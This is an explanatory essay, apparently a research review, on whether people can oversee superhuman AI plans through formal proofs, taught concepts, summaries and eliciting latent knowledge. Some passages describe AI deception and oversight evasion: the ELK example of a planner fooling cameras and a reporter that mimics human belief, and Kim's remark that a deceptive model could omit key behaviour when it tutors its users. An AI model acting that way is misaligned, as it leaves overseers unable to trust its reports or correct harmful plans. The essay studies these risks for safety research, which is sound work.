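Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one place, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. In another, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A reader of the paper may therefore be in the same position as someone who reads QUEEN's explanation to learn about Leela's move.

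People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes fifty published theorems that people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in eleven of the translations. Seven other theorems were false as published because they left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A separate collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 such corrections.

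Still, Lean greatly reduces what a person has to read. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, but the theorem's statement and definitions are usually much shorter. An accurate statement whose proof Lean has verified is a faithful summary of the proof for someone who only needs to decide whether to accept the theorem as true, but not for a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem.

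### Plans without a formal standard

People can check a result without understanding it when the standard of success is formal, meaning exact enough for a computer to apply. Checkmate and proof validity are both formal standards. The reviewer has to understand the standard and trust the checking program, but can accept a 549-move win or a thousand-page proof without following it.

Move 37 is a less clear case. The rules of Go determine who won the game, but no one has proved that the move was the best available, and AlphaGo might have won without it. People trust such moves mainly because the programs that make them keep winning. That kind of trust requires many attempts with clear results, and a government can't reorganize its hospitals often enough to measure how often the plan works.

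Suppose a planner proposes to close two of a region's five emergency departments and expand the other three. A computer can check some parts of the plan against a formal standard. It can confirm that the rota gives every nurse enough rest, that the budget adds up and that the average wait in the planner's model falls from five hours to three. Lean could verify a proof of that last claim, but the proof would be about the model, which may be wrong about the region. One village would also now be seventy minutes from the nearest emergency department, which the average wait doesn't show.

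The government could add a limit on travel time and another on how crowded the remaining wards may get. Each addition would improve the standard, but someone has to think of it first. Translating theorems is easier, because a theorem already has an exact meaning, yet people still made mistakes in eleven of fifty. A region's residents don't agree on what a good hospital system is, and an economic plan would raise the same problem across many more areas of life. Reviewers could leave the rota and the budget to a computer, but they would have to decide for themselves how much a shorter average wait is worth to a village with no emergency department nearby.

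## Can people be taught the concepts they lack?

A reviewer has a harder task when a plan's main consequence is something they have no concept for than when it is a familiar harm, such as villagers being seventy minutes from an emergency department. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim of Google DeepMind gives an everyday example of a missing concept, the Korean word *jeong*. She describes it as an attachment stronger than liking someone but weaker than loving them, which is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says she would have to tell people a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood it.

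Suppose an official at a foreign bank must decide whether to approve a plan to move an old Korean village into flats in five different towns. The summary lists larger homes, shorter journeys to work and "less contact with neighbours". The official takes the last item to mean losing friendships that people can replace within a year or two, and approves the plan. Nothing in the summary is false, and a more exact figure for the lost contact wouldn't correct the official's misunderstanding. Two more sentences might, by explaining that these attachments took forty years to form and that the older residents won't live long enough to form them again.

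A paragraph like that can often supply a missing concept. Sometimes reviewers don't need the concept. The councillors of 1250 didn't once they heard that the cooling machines would burn people's skin. Reviewers need to be taught the concept when no familiar consequence captures what is at stake, or when they want to check the planner's claim for themselves.

### Kim's two circles

Kim pictures what people know as a circle, *H*, and what machines know as a partly overlapping circle, *M*. She is most interested in *M − H*, the knowledge that machines have and people don't. She places AlphaGo's move 37 there because she thinks Go players still can't generalize it.

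There is good evidence that human and AI concepts overlap. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between its internal representations and many human chess concepts. The match may be worse in the later stages of a network's processing. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. However, the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that the test couldn't detect.

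Kim thinks her field went wrong for years by treating *M* and *H* as the same. Researchers explained image classifiers with maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a prediction. In 2018 she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps looked virtually the same as before. People had been reading familiar-looking explanations that told them little about the network.

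### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find chess concepts in *M − H* and teach them to some of the world's best players.

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. A search explores possible continuations and settles on a preferred line of play. Schut and colleagues compared this line with worse ones that the search had also considered. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the positions on the preferred line higher scores than those on the worse lines:

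*minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|*

*subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t*

Here *zₜ⁺* is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *zₜ⁻* is the list after *t* moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. (Taken literally, weights of zero would satisfy the condition, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.)

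Suppose a layer had only three activations, (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 3 using only one of the three activations. Keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a "sparse" concept that depends on few activations. The problem is also convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. If a plan is meant to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

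Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas using positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They searched two layers of the network where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games did. In one of these layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, while positions from grandmasters' games varied in 7,857.

Most of the resulting candidates failed one of two tests. The first was whether AlphaZero could teach the concept to a student, an earlier version of itself that chose the same move as AlphaZero in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The student trained on some of these positions and then tried others it hadn't seen. It improved much more than a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

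The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

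### Four grandmasters

Each surviving concept became a set of puzzles, which were positions where the concept's weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. Four current or former world champions each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept (one was missing from the final round), then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

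| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. On the ninth move, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same trade would have left White in a losing position.

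Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The new concept combined these ideas in a position where doing so went against human principles. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that their description of the concept may be incomplete and that it isn't immediately clear what its puzzles have in common, so the grandmaster apparently learned something that nobody could summarize.

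All the players improved, but there were only four of them, and each had only four puzzles per concept in each round. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because counts like these imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, unless they calculated it another way. With an error that large, the gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence would be much weaker than reported.

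The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They trained a second neural student on random positions to control for general improvement, but they report no comparable group of human players. They call the study a proof of concept. The study also favours teachable concepts, because the first test discarded any that couldn't be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero.

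For plan review, the way the puzzles were scored matters more than the number of players. Grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which is a useful skill for them because the goal for both is to win. But a reviewer has to decide whether the planner's choice is acceptable. Suppose an official studies fifty irrigation schemes and learns to predict which one the planner will recommend. If the planner leaves out the effects on drinking water outside the valley, the official's predictions will be right because the official has learned to leave them out too.

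### What professional Go players learned

Professional Go provides a much larger test, though an unplanned one. After AlphaGo's victories, players began to train with superhuman programs. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice, involving 58 billion generated alternative game patterns.

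Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

This evidence covers a whole profession, but it doesn't show whether players understood the programs' moves or memorized them. A player who memorizes a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program marks the moves. Every group of professionals also had access to the programs, so other changes in how people trained may have contributed. Go players could also use an idea before anyone had explained it, because they could test it in their next game, which is rarely possible with hospital closures.

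### A system that teaches its user

AlphaZero could only show grandmasters its moves, and they had to work out the idea themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models act more like tutors. In "agentic interpretability", a model holds a long conversation with a user, estimates what that user knows, and uses this to help them build a better picture of the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the model's internal parts.

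In one of their hypothetical examples, a language model with AlphaZero's skill finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It therefore introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and designs puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the range between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help the zone of proximal development.

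To test the lesson, the player predicts whether the concept applies in new positions, and the tester compares the predictions with the model's answers. If nobody can get reliable answers from the model, Kim and colleagues suggest another measure, such as whether the player's rating improves. The rating is a better test for anyone who distrusts the teacher, because it depends on winning games against other people.

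Kim and colleagues discuss some serious difficulties with the proposal. Models have little understanding of why they behave as they do, so even a cooperative one may teach a false account of itself. Each learner's answers also change the rest of the conversation, which makes experiments hard to repeat. A model that deceives its user might leave out the most important behaviour, so Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internals, since a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

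That warning about high stakes applies to a planner whose proposals could harm millions of people. Tutoring might still help a reviewer understand such a planner, but relying on the planner's lessons as the only evidence about its plans would be risky.

### New words for machine concepts

A tutor also needs a name for the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines should coin new words for ideas they don't share, partly because a familiar word hides differences. For example, researchers found part of a network that tracked positive and negative opinions and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new label would have reminded them that the machine's version of sentiment might differ from theirs. A word also makes a concept easier to combine with others. Without the word "house", people could still describe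 a house in a sentence each time, but they would find it hard to talk about houseboats or courthouses.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, but they expect it to be too cumbersome for regular use. Such a description might be fine for one decision about one plan, but a new word becomes worthwhile when reviewers will meet the same concept in many plans.

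As a demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third, *good_M*, stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and people could use it in prompts to find out what kinds of answers fit that concept.

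The model gets much more from such a word than a person does, because it receives a list of numbers that changes what it writes, while the person receives only a label. Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. If an irrigation plan scored highly on *good_M*, a reviewer would have to study many examples to learn what the score meant, and might find that it mostly meant large harvests.

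### What the lessons would cost

Kim says that coaches of world chess champions spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new idea, because the champions already know so much. She spent hours, if not days, trying to understand one of AlphaZero's concepts, even though she had worked on the project. A minister reviewing an AI system's plan may have only an afternoon to understand all of it.

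A plan could also require several new concepts at once. If a reviewer had an 8 in 13 chance of making progress on each, as the grandmasters did, their chance of making progress on all five concepts behind a plan would be

*(8/13)⁵ ≈ 9%*

assuming the chances are independent. Five specialists could learn one concept each, but someone would still have to combine their conclusions. On the other hand, a concept that took a year to learn might help with the next hundred plans, much as one course in statistics helps an official read many studies. Teaching therefore seems better suited to a permanent staff of reviewers than to a minister facing a single decision.

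Lessons also let the planner influence how reviewers will later judge its work. Suppose it teaches them about "safe pumping" using twenty real aquifers that all refill quickly. It describes each one accurately, and every reviewer passes the final test. They then approve wells over an aquifer that refills slowly, because the course never prepared them to ask how fast an aquifer refills. This could happen even if the planner meant no harm, since it may have picked those aquifers because they made the clearest lessons.

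The reviewers would be safer if someone other than the planner chose the test cases. Hydrologists have decades of water measurements from aquifers the planner didn't select. If reviewers can use the new concept to predict those measurements, they have learned something about water, not just how to agree with the planner.

### Could the gap be as wide as with ants?

All of this assumes that a person can eventually learn the concept. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people serving ants according to the ants' own wishes. In one scenario, people may only inform the ants. They can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many of the ants. In another, people may take only actions that the ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies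 collapse. Conitzer suggests that a superintelligent system might likewise have options that fit human concepts badly or not at all.

In another scenario, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. This is a problem for the definition of a faithful summary, which requires the ideal decision, *d\**, to be the one the same reviewer would make with full understanding. If full understanding required a very different mind, it would be unclear whose decision *d\** was, and no summary could be called faithful or unfaithful to it.

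Unlike ants, people can write things down, divide up problems, build instruments, and spend generations on ideas that no individual could develop alone. Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI could keep extending human understanding, but sees no reason to be confident that it will reach everything important. His evidence is quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. This seems to matter less for review than he suggests, since engineers who lack that intuition can still predict how a laser will behave and whether it will damage someone's eyes. But they can do this because earlier physicists turned the theory into reliable calculations, which a reviewer may not have for a new planner's ideas.

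Conitzer also points out that many dangerous systems would be less extreme. A system might work much faster than people, or be far better at engineering, without having concepts that people could never learn. Teaching people the concepts they lack has a better chance of working with such systems.

### Telling a slow lesson from an impossible one

A learner who makes no progress may have reached a human limit, or may only need more time, a better teacher or another concept first. The grandmaster study can't distinguish these cases. Suppose every lesson had worked equally well and raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With only four puzzles before and four after, about 34% of the concepts would still show no improvement, just by luck. That is between four and five of the 13, and the study found five, so perhaps all of the concepts were learnable. The players also had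 a fixed amount of time, and Schut and colleagues think more time might have produced deeper insights.

A better test would follow several learners for months, with dozens of new puzzles on each concept and a comparison group that studied other strong games. If the learners' scores kept rising above the comparison group's, the concept would be slow to learn but learnable. If everyone's scores stayed flat, the neural student's results with the same examples would help explain why. If it had learned quickly, the examples probably contained the idea, and the difficulty would lie with the human learners or with teaching by examples alone.

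If reviewers still can't predict the results of old cases when a decision is due, they don't yet understand the concept well enough to judge a plan that depends on it. They can postpone the decision or ask the planner for a plan that relies on concepts they already have. Even years of flat scores wouldn't prove that people could never learn the concept, because someone might later find a better way to teach it, but reviewers don't need that proof to choose either option.

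## How much do language models omit or distort when they summarize long material?

A reviewer who knows every concept a plan depends on can still make the wrong decision if the summary is false or incomplete. Researchers have measured how often language models make such errors when summarizing scientific papers, news stories, legal files and books, which people can read for themselves. These error rates are a rough minimum for summaries of superhuman plans, because a model that leaves the settlement out of its summary of a lawsuit is unlikely to do better on a plan too hard for anyone to check.

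### Five kinds of error

Suppose engineers test the irrigation wells on twelve fields and write a 200-page report. Harvests rose by about 20% on sandy soil over two dry summers, though better seed may explain part of the gain. Meanwhile, the water in a well just across the district boundary fell by three metres. A summary could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention | The summary mentions an inspection that never took place |
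| Overgeneralization | "The wells raise harvests in the valley", with nothing about sandy soil or dry summers |
| Lost qualification | "Harvests rose by 20% on sandy soil in two dry summers", with nothing about the seed |
| Omission | Nothing about the well across the boundary |
| Uneven coverage | Plenty of detail from the opening and closing chapters, but little from the middle ones, which contain the measurements |

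The categories overlap, since leaving out the words "on sandy soil" is a small omission that produces an overgeneralization.

Omission is the hardest of these to measure. A checker can find inventions by looking in the source for support for each claim in the summary, which is manageable because a one-page summary might contain forty claims. But a one-page summary of a 200-page report rightly leaves out most of the report, so to find the omissions that matter, the checker has to read the whole report and decide what belonged in the summary.

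Automatic measures of omission and distortion can easily be wrong. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model trained to give two texts a high similarity score only if they share nearly all their facts. On 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, its scores had a correlation of 0.02 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.21 before the training. The trained model probably gave good summaries low scores because they left out facts from the articles.

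### Claims broader than the evidence

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It looked for summaries that turned a result about the people in a study into a claim about a whole group, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

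One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who read only the summary wouldn't know that the evidence covered half a year, or that the original conclusion made no claim about safety.

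Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more, and for most models the number rose when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
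| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the instruction backfired. They suspect that models' general tendency to draw broad conclusions comes partly from training, because people who rate models' answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, also had an effect. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

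Many of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted would not mislead anyone. One original said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. They counted this as an overgeneralization because the model changed the past tense to the present. They didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. Their figures therefore measure how often models broaden a claim, which happens more often than a summary changes a reader's decision.

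Answers about the news contain similar distortions. In mid-2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a test in which journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants.

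Small changes of wording were often enough to mislead. After a British court quashed a man's murder conviction, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation "following his exoneration". According to the BBC article it cited, they had reopened it while his appeal was still under way, so ChatGPT's version was unfair to the police. In another answer, Perplexity put quotation marks around a union leader's complaint about pay but changed her words. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

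This error rate includes mistakes in finding sources as well as in summarizing them, because the assistants had to find their own. Some mistakes came from old articles. For example, three assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

In the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, even though the first test used paid versions of most of the assistants and the second used free versions. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the BBC graded 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second.

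Later studies don't settle whether the improvement has continued. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish replication. The company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. But Forum AI asked different questions and used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its figure isn't comparable with the EBU's.

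### Facts that disappear

Lawsuits are a better test of omission because experts have written good summaries of many of them. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used 100 civil rights cases from a public website where legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary. Twelve models summarized the case files, which ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Another model compared each summary with the expert's, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement.

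The best of the twelve models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 55% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries, even though its instructions defined every item on the list. About 67% of the details it included matched the expert's. The other third included true details that the expert had left out, as well as invented ones. For ten of the twelve models, the match rate was at least ten percentage points higher than the coverage rate, so Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they invent.

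The EBU's graders, by contrast, found more inaccuracy than missing context. But they had no checklist, and omissions are easy to miss when graders aren't looking for particular facts.

Models did well on simple items such as the filing date but struggled with rarer, more complicated ones such as settlements, which matter far more to a reader who wants to know how a case ended. The scoring gives more weight to items that contain more separate details, whether or not those items matter more to the reader. Like the other studies here, this one doesn't test whether readers of the summary would make the same decision as readers of the file.

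Performance also fell as the files grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest cases than on the shortest, even though it can read a million tokens at once. GPT-5 was an exception, but it scored lower than Gemini on average. When models filled in the checklist while going through the documents piece by piece, they recovered an average of 28 percentage points more of the details than the top models' summaries contained. The models could therefore find much of the missing information, but left it out when they had to choose what to put in a summary.

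A checklist helps only with the items on it. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 per summary. On these facts, the best model's summaries scored only 17.3 out of 100 for overlap with the experts'. Two experts might not agree much either, since they have so many facts to choose from. But the result is discouraging for a government whose checklist covers twelve costs and benefits but omits the neighbours' drinking water, because a model's summary might omit it too.

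### Are people more faithful?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, asked graduate students to rate summaries of 15 scientific papers for general readers. Each paper had one summary by a person and four by AI systems, and three students rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. The human summaries scored highest for faithfulness. GPT-4o did worst overall. It called the cerebellum the brain's "command center for motor control", but the cerebellum fine-tunes movements rather than initiating them.

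The study used a small sample of fifteen papers, but it also shows that a bad measure can reverse the ranking of human and model summaries. An automatic check against the original paper alone gave human summaries of science news an average score of 45 out of 100 and the best model's summaries 72. When the check also used Wikipedia, the human summaries scored 82 and the model's 75. People often add true background information that isn't in the paper, and the narrower check had counted it as made up.

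Dongqi Liu also led a larger comparison of human summaries with those of newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) covered five collections of documents and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. Although less informative, the models' summaries were longer than the human ones for sources of the same length.

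This may explain why readers in earlier studies preferred models' summaries, since someone who gives a single overall verdict may be rewarding smooth prose. A reviewer who judges a planner's summaries by how clear they seem could make the same mistake. Some of the sources behind the 2026 ratings were extremely long, so the crowd workers may not have read enough of them to judge faithfulness well.

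Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with those medical experts wrote for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to draw broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, that ratio would mean that about 62% of the models' did, or about 2.5 times the share.

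All these human summaries came from writers who had time, knew the subject and had no reason to reassure anybody. People who brief their managers during a crisis often lack those advantages.

### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage and presented their findings to NASA in slides. In the title of one slide, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the method tended to overestimate how deeply foam would penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. At the bottom of the slide, they noted that the piece that hit the wing had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

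The foam was about 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the title. Managers decided the strike was not a safety problem. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced the slide in its 2003 report, with criticisms by Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying information. The Board found it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". It didn't blame the slide alone for the accident, which had deeper causes in how NASA handled safety.

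Someone checking the slide for omissions would have found the crucial fact there, in the correct units. But a summary can contain every fact relevant to the decision and still be unfaithful if a reassuring title leads readers to skip the key one at the bottom. None of the model studies above measured this failure directly.

The Board also observed that explanations and supporting details drop out as information passes from analysts to middle managers to senior ones. AI systems that summarize other summaries have the same problem.

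### When errors compound

OpenAI researchers tried layered summaries in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model, a version of GPT-3, could read only about 1,500 words at a time, so it summarized a book in short sections, then summarized those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. They wanted people to be able to check each step without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the books rated the final summary as highly as an average human-written one only about 5% of the time.

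Two later studies examined problems in book summaries. For *BooookScore* (2023), people marked confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries without having read the books, so they could notice an omission only if it left a visible gap. The reviewers for *FABLES* (2024) had read the books. They checked 3,158 claims in summaries of 26 recent novels and other books, and judged about 90% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with 70% to 80% for the other models. They also complained that summaries left out events and overemphasized the end of the book.

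Models can now read a whole book at once, so they no longer have to summarize it in layers, but reading the full text doesn't always improve the summary. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 well-known books. Summaries written from the full text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the models often did better from memory. Good summaries of famous books are therefore weak evidence that models can accurately summarize a new plan, which no model can remember.

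A large enough plan will still need layers, as will the combined records of thousands of AI agents. If each of four levels keeps a given caveat with probability 0.9, and the levels are independent, the caveat survives all four with probability

*0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66*

If the right decision depends on three such caveats, the chance that all three survive is about 28%. For one caveat to have a 95% chance of surviving, each level would have to keep it about 98.7% of the time.

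Later levels may also be harder than earlier ones. If each level shortens the text to a tenth of its length, a million-word plan shrinks to 100,000 words, then 10,000, 1,000, and finally 100. A twenty-word caveat takes up almost none of the original plan but a fifth of the final summary, so there is much more reason to cut it at the last level.

The losses are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the same model writes the summaries at every level and always drops one kind of caveat, such as harms to people outside the project, but keeps all the others. If that kind makes up a tenth of the caveats, 90% survive all four levels, which looks much better than 66%. But every summary would omit the caveat about the neighbours' water, and repeating the process wouldn't recover it.

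### What lower error rates would show

Most of these figures come from models that their makers have already replaced, and the figures will probably keep improving. Error rates close to zero would show that a model can find what matters in a long text and report it without exaggeration. That would help anyone reviewing a plan made up mostly of familiar things, such as a hospital budget or a construction schedule.

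A clean test result would be weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. If testers examined 300 summaries and found no decision-relevant omission, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a 1% failure rate would produce a clean result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an official who approved 500 plans a year would read about five unfaithful summaries. This estimate also assumes the plans resemble the test documents, which is doubtful for plans nobody could have written before.

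The tests also depend on people who know what the summary should have contained. If nobody understands a plan, testers could partly get around this problem by adding facts to it themselves. For example, they could insert into a million-word plan a paragraph saying that the new wells will drain the next district's aquifer, then check whether the summary mentions it. They wouldn't need to understand the rest of the plan, and they could repeat the test with hundreds of different harms.

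However, the inserted paragraph would describe a harm that people already understand, in plain words and in one place. In a real plan, readers might have to infer the same harm from pumping rates on page 300 and a map of the aquifer on page 2,000, and a summarizer that reliably reported the paragraph could still fail to connect the two. If the planner had worked out the connection but never written it down, even a perfect summary would leave it out.

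## Can a system be made to report what it knows about its plan?

Latent knowledge is any fact that a planning model has worked out and represents internally but doesn't state in its output. Reviewers would need a way to extract such facts from the model itself.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu analysed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group. They write about training methods, but their main example is a kind of plan review, in which a system proposes actions and people approve those whose predicted results look good.

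### A diamond in a vault

The system in their example guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and traps that people don't know how to operate. People can see the room only through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. Another part searches for a sequence whose forecast people would like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the forecast video instead. The predictor and the search together act as the planner, and the video serves as the summary.

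Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the sequence. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video correctly without taking the fake or the picture into account, and in this limited sense it knows about the theft.

Christiano and colleagues want to add a third part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without learning how the theft would work. Someone reviewing the irrigation scheme could likewise ask whether everyone who has drinking water now will still have it in twenty years.

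Extra cameras might also expose a theft, but if the system guarding the diamond were capable enough, it could find plans that fool all of them, so people would have to keep adding more.

### Two reporters with the same score

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. They might let a much weaker AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter when its answers match their own. They would then have to hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger system does something they can't evaluate.

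Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor knows into terms that people use. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are in the room. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?":

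| Case | Camera shows | Diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a trap stops the thief | Diamond | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an open theft | Empty pedestal | Gone | No | No |
| Training: a crooked photo covers the lens | Obvious photo of a diamond | Gone | No | No |
| Later: perfect tampering | Diamond | Gone | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which can't be part of the training data because people would label it wrongly. Adding a million more cases like the first three wouldn't help. If people mislabeled a few cases, the human simulator would even score higher, because it would copy their mistakes.

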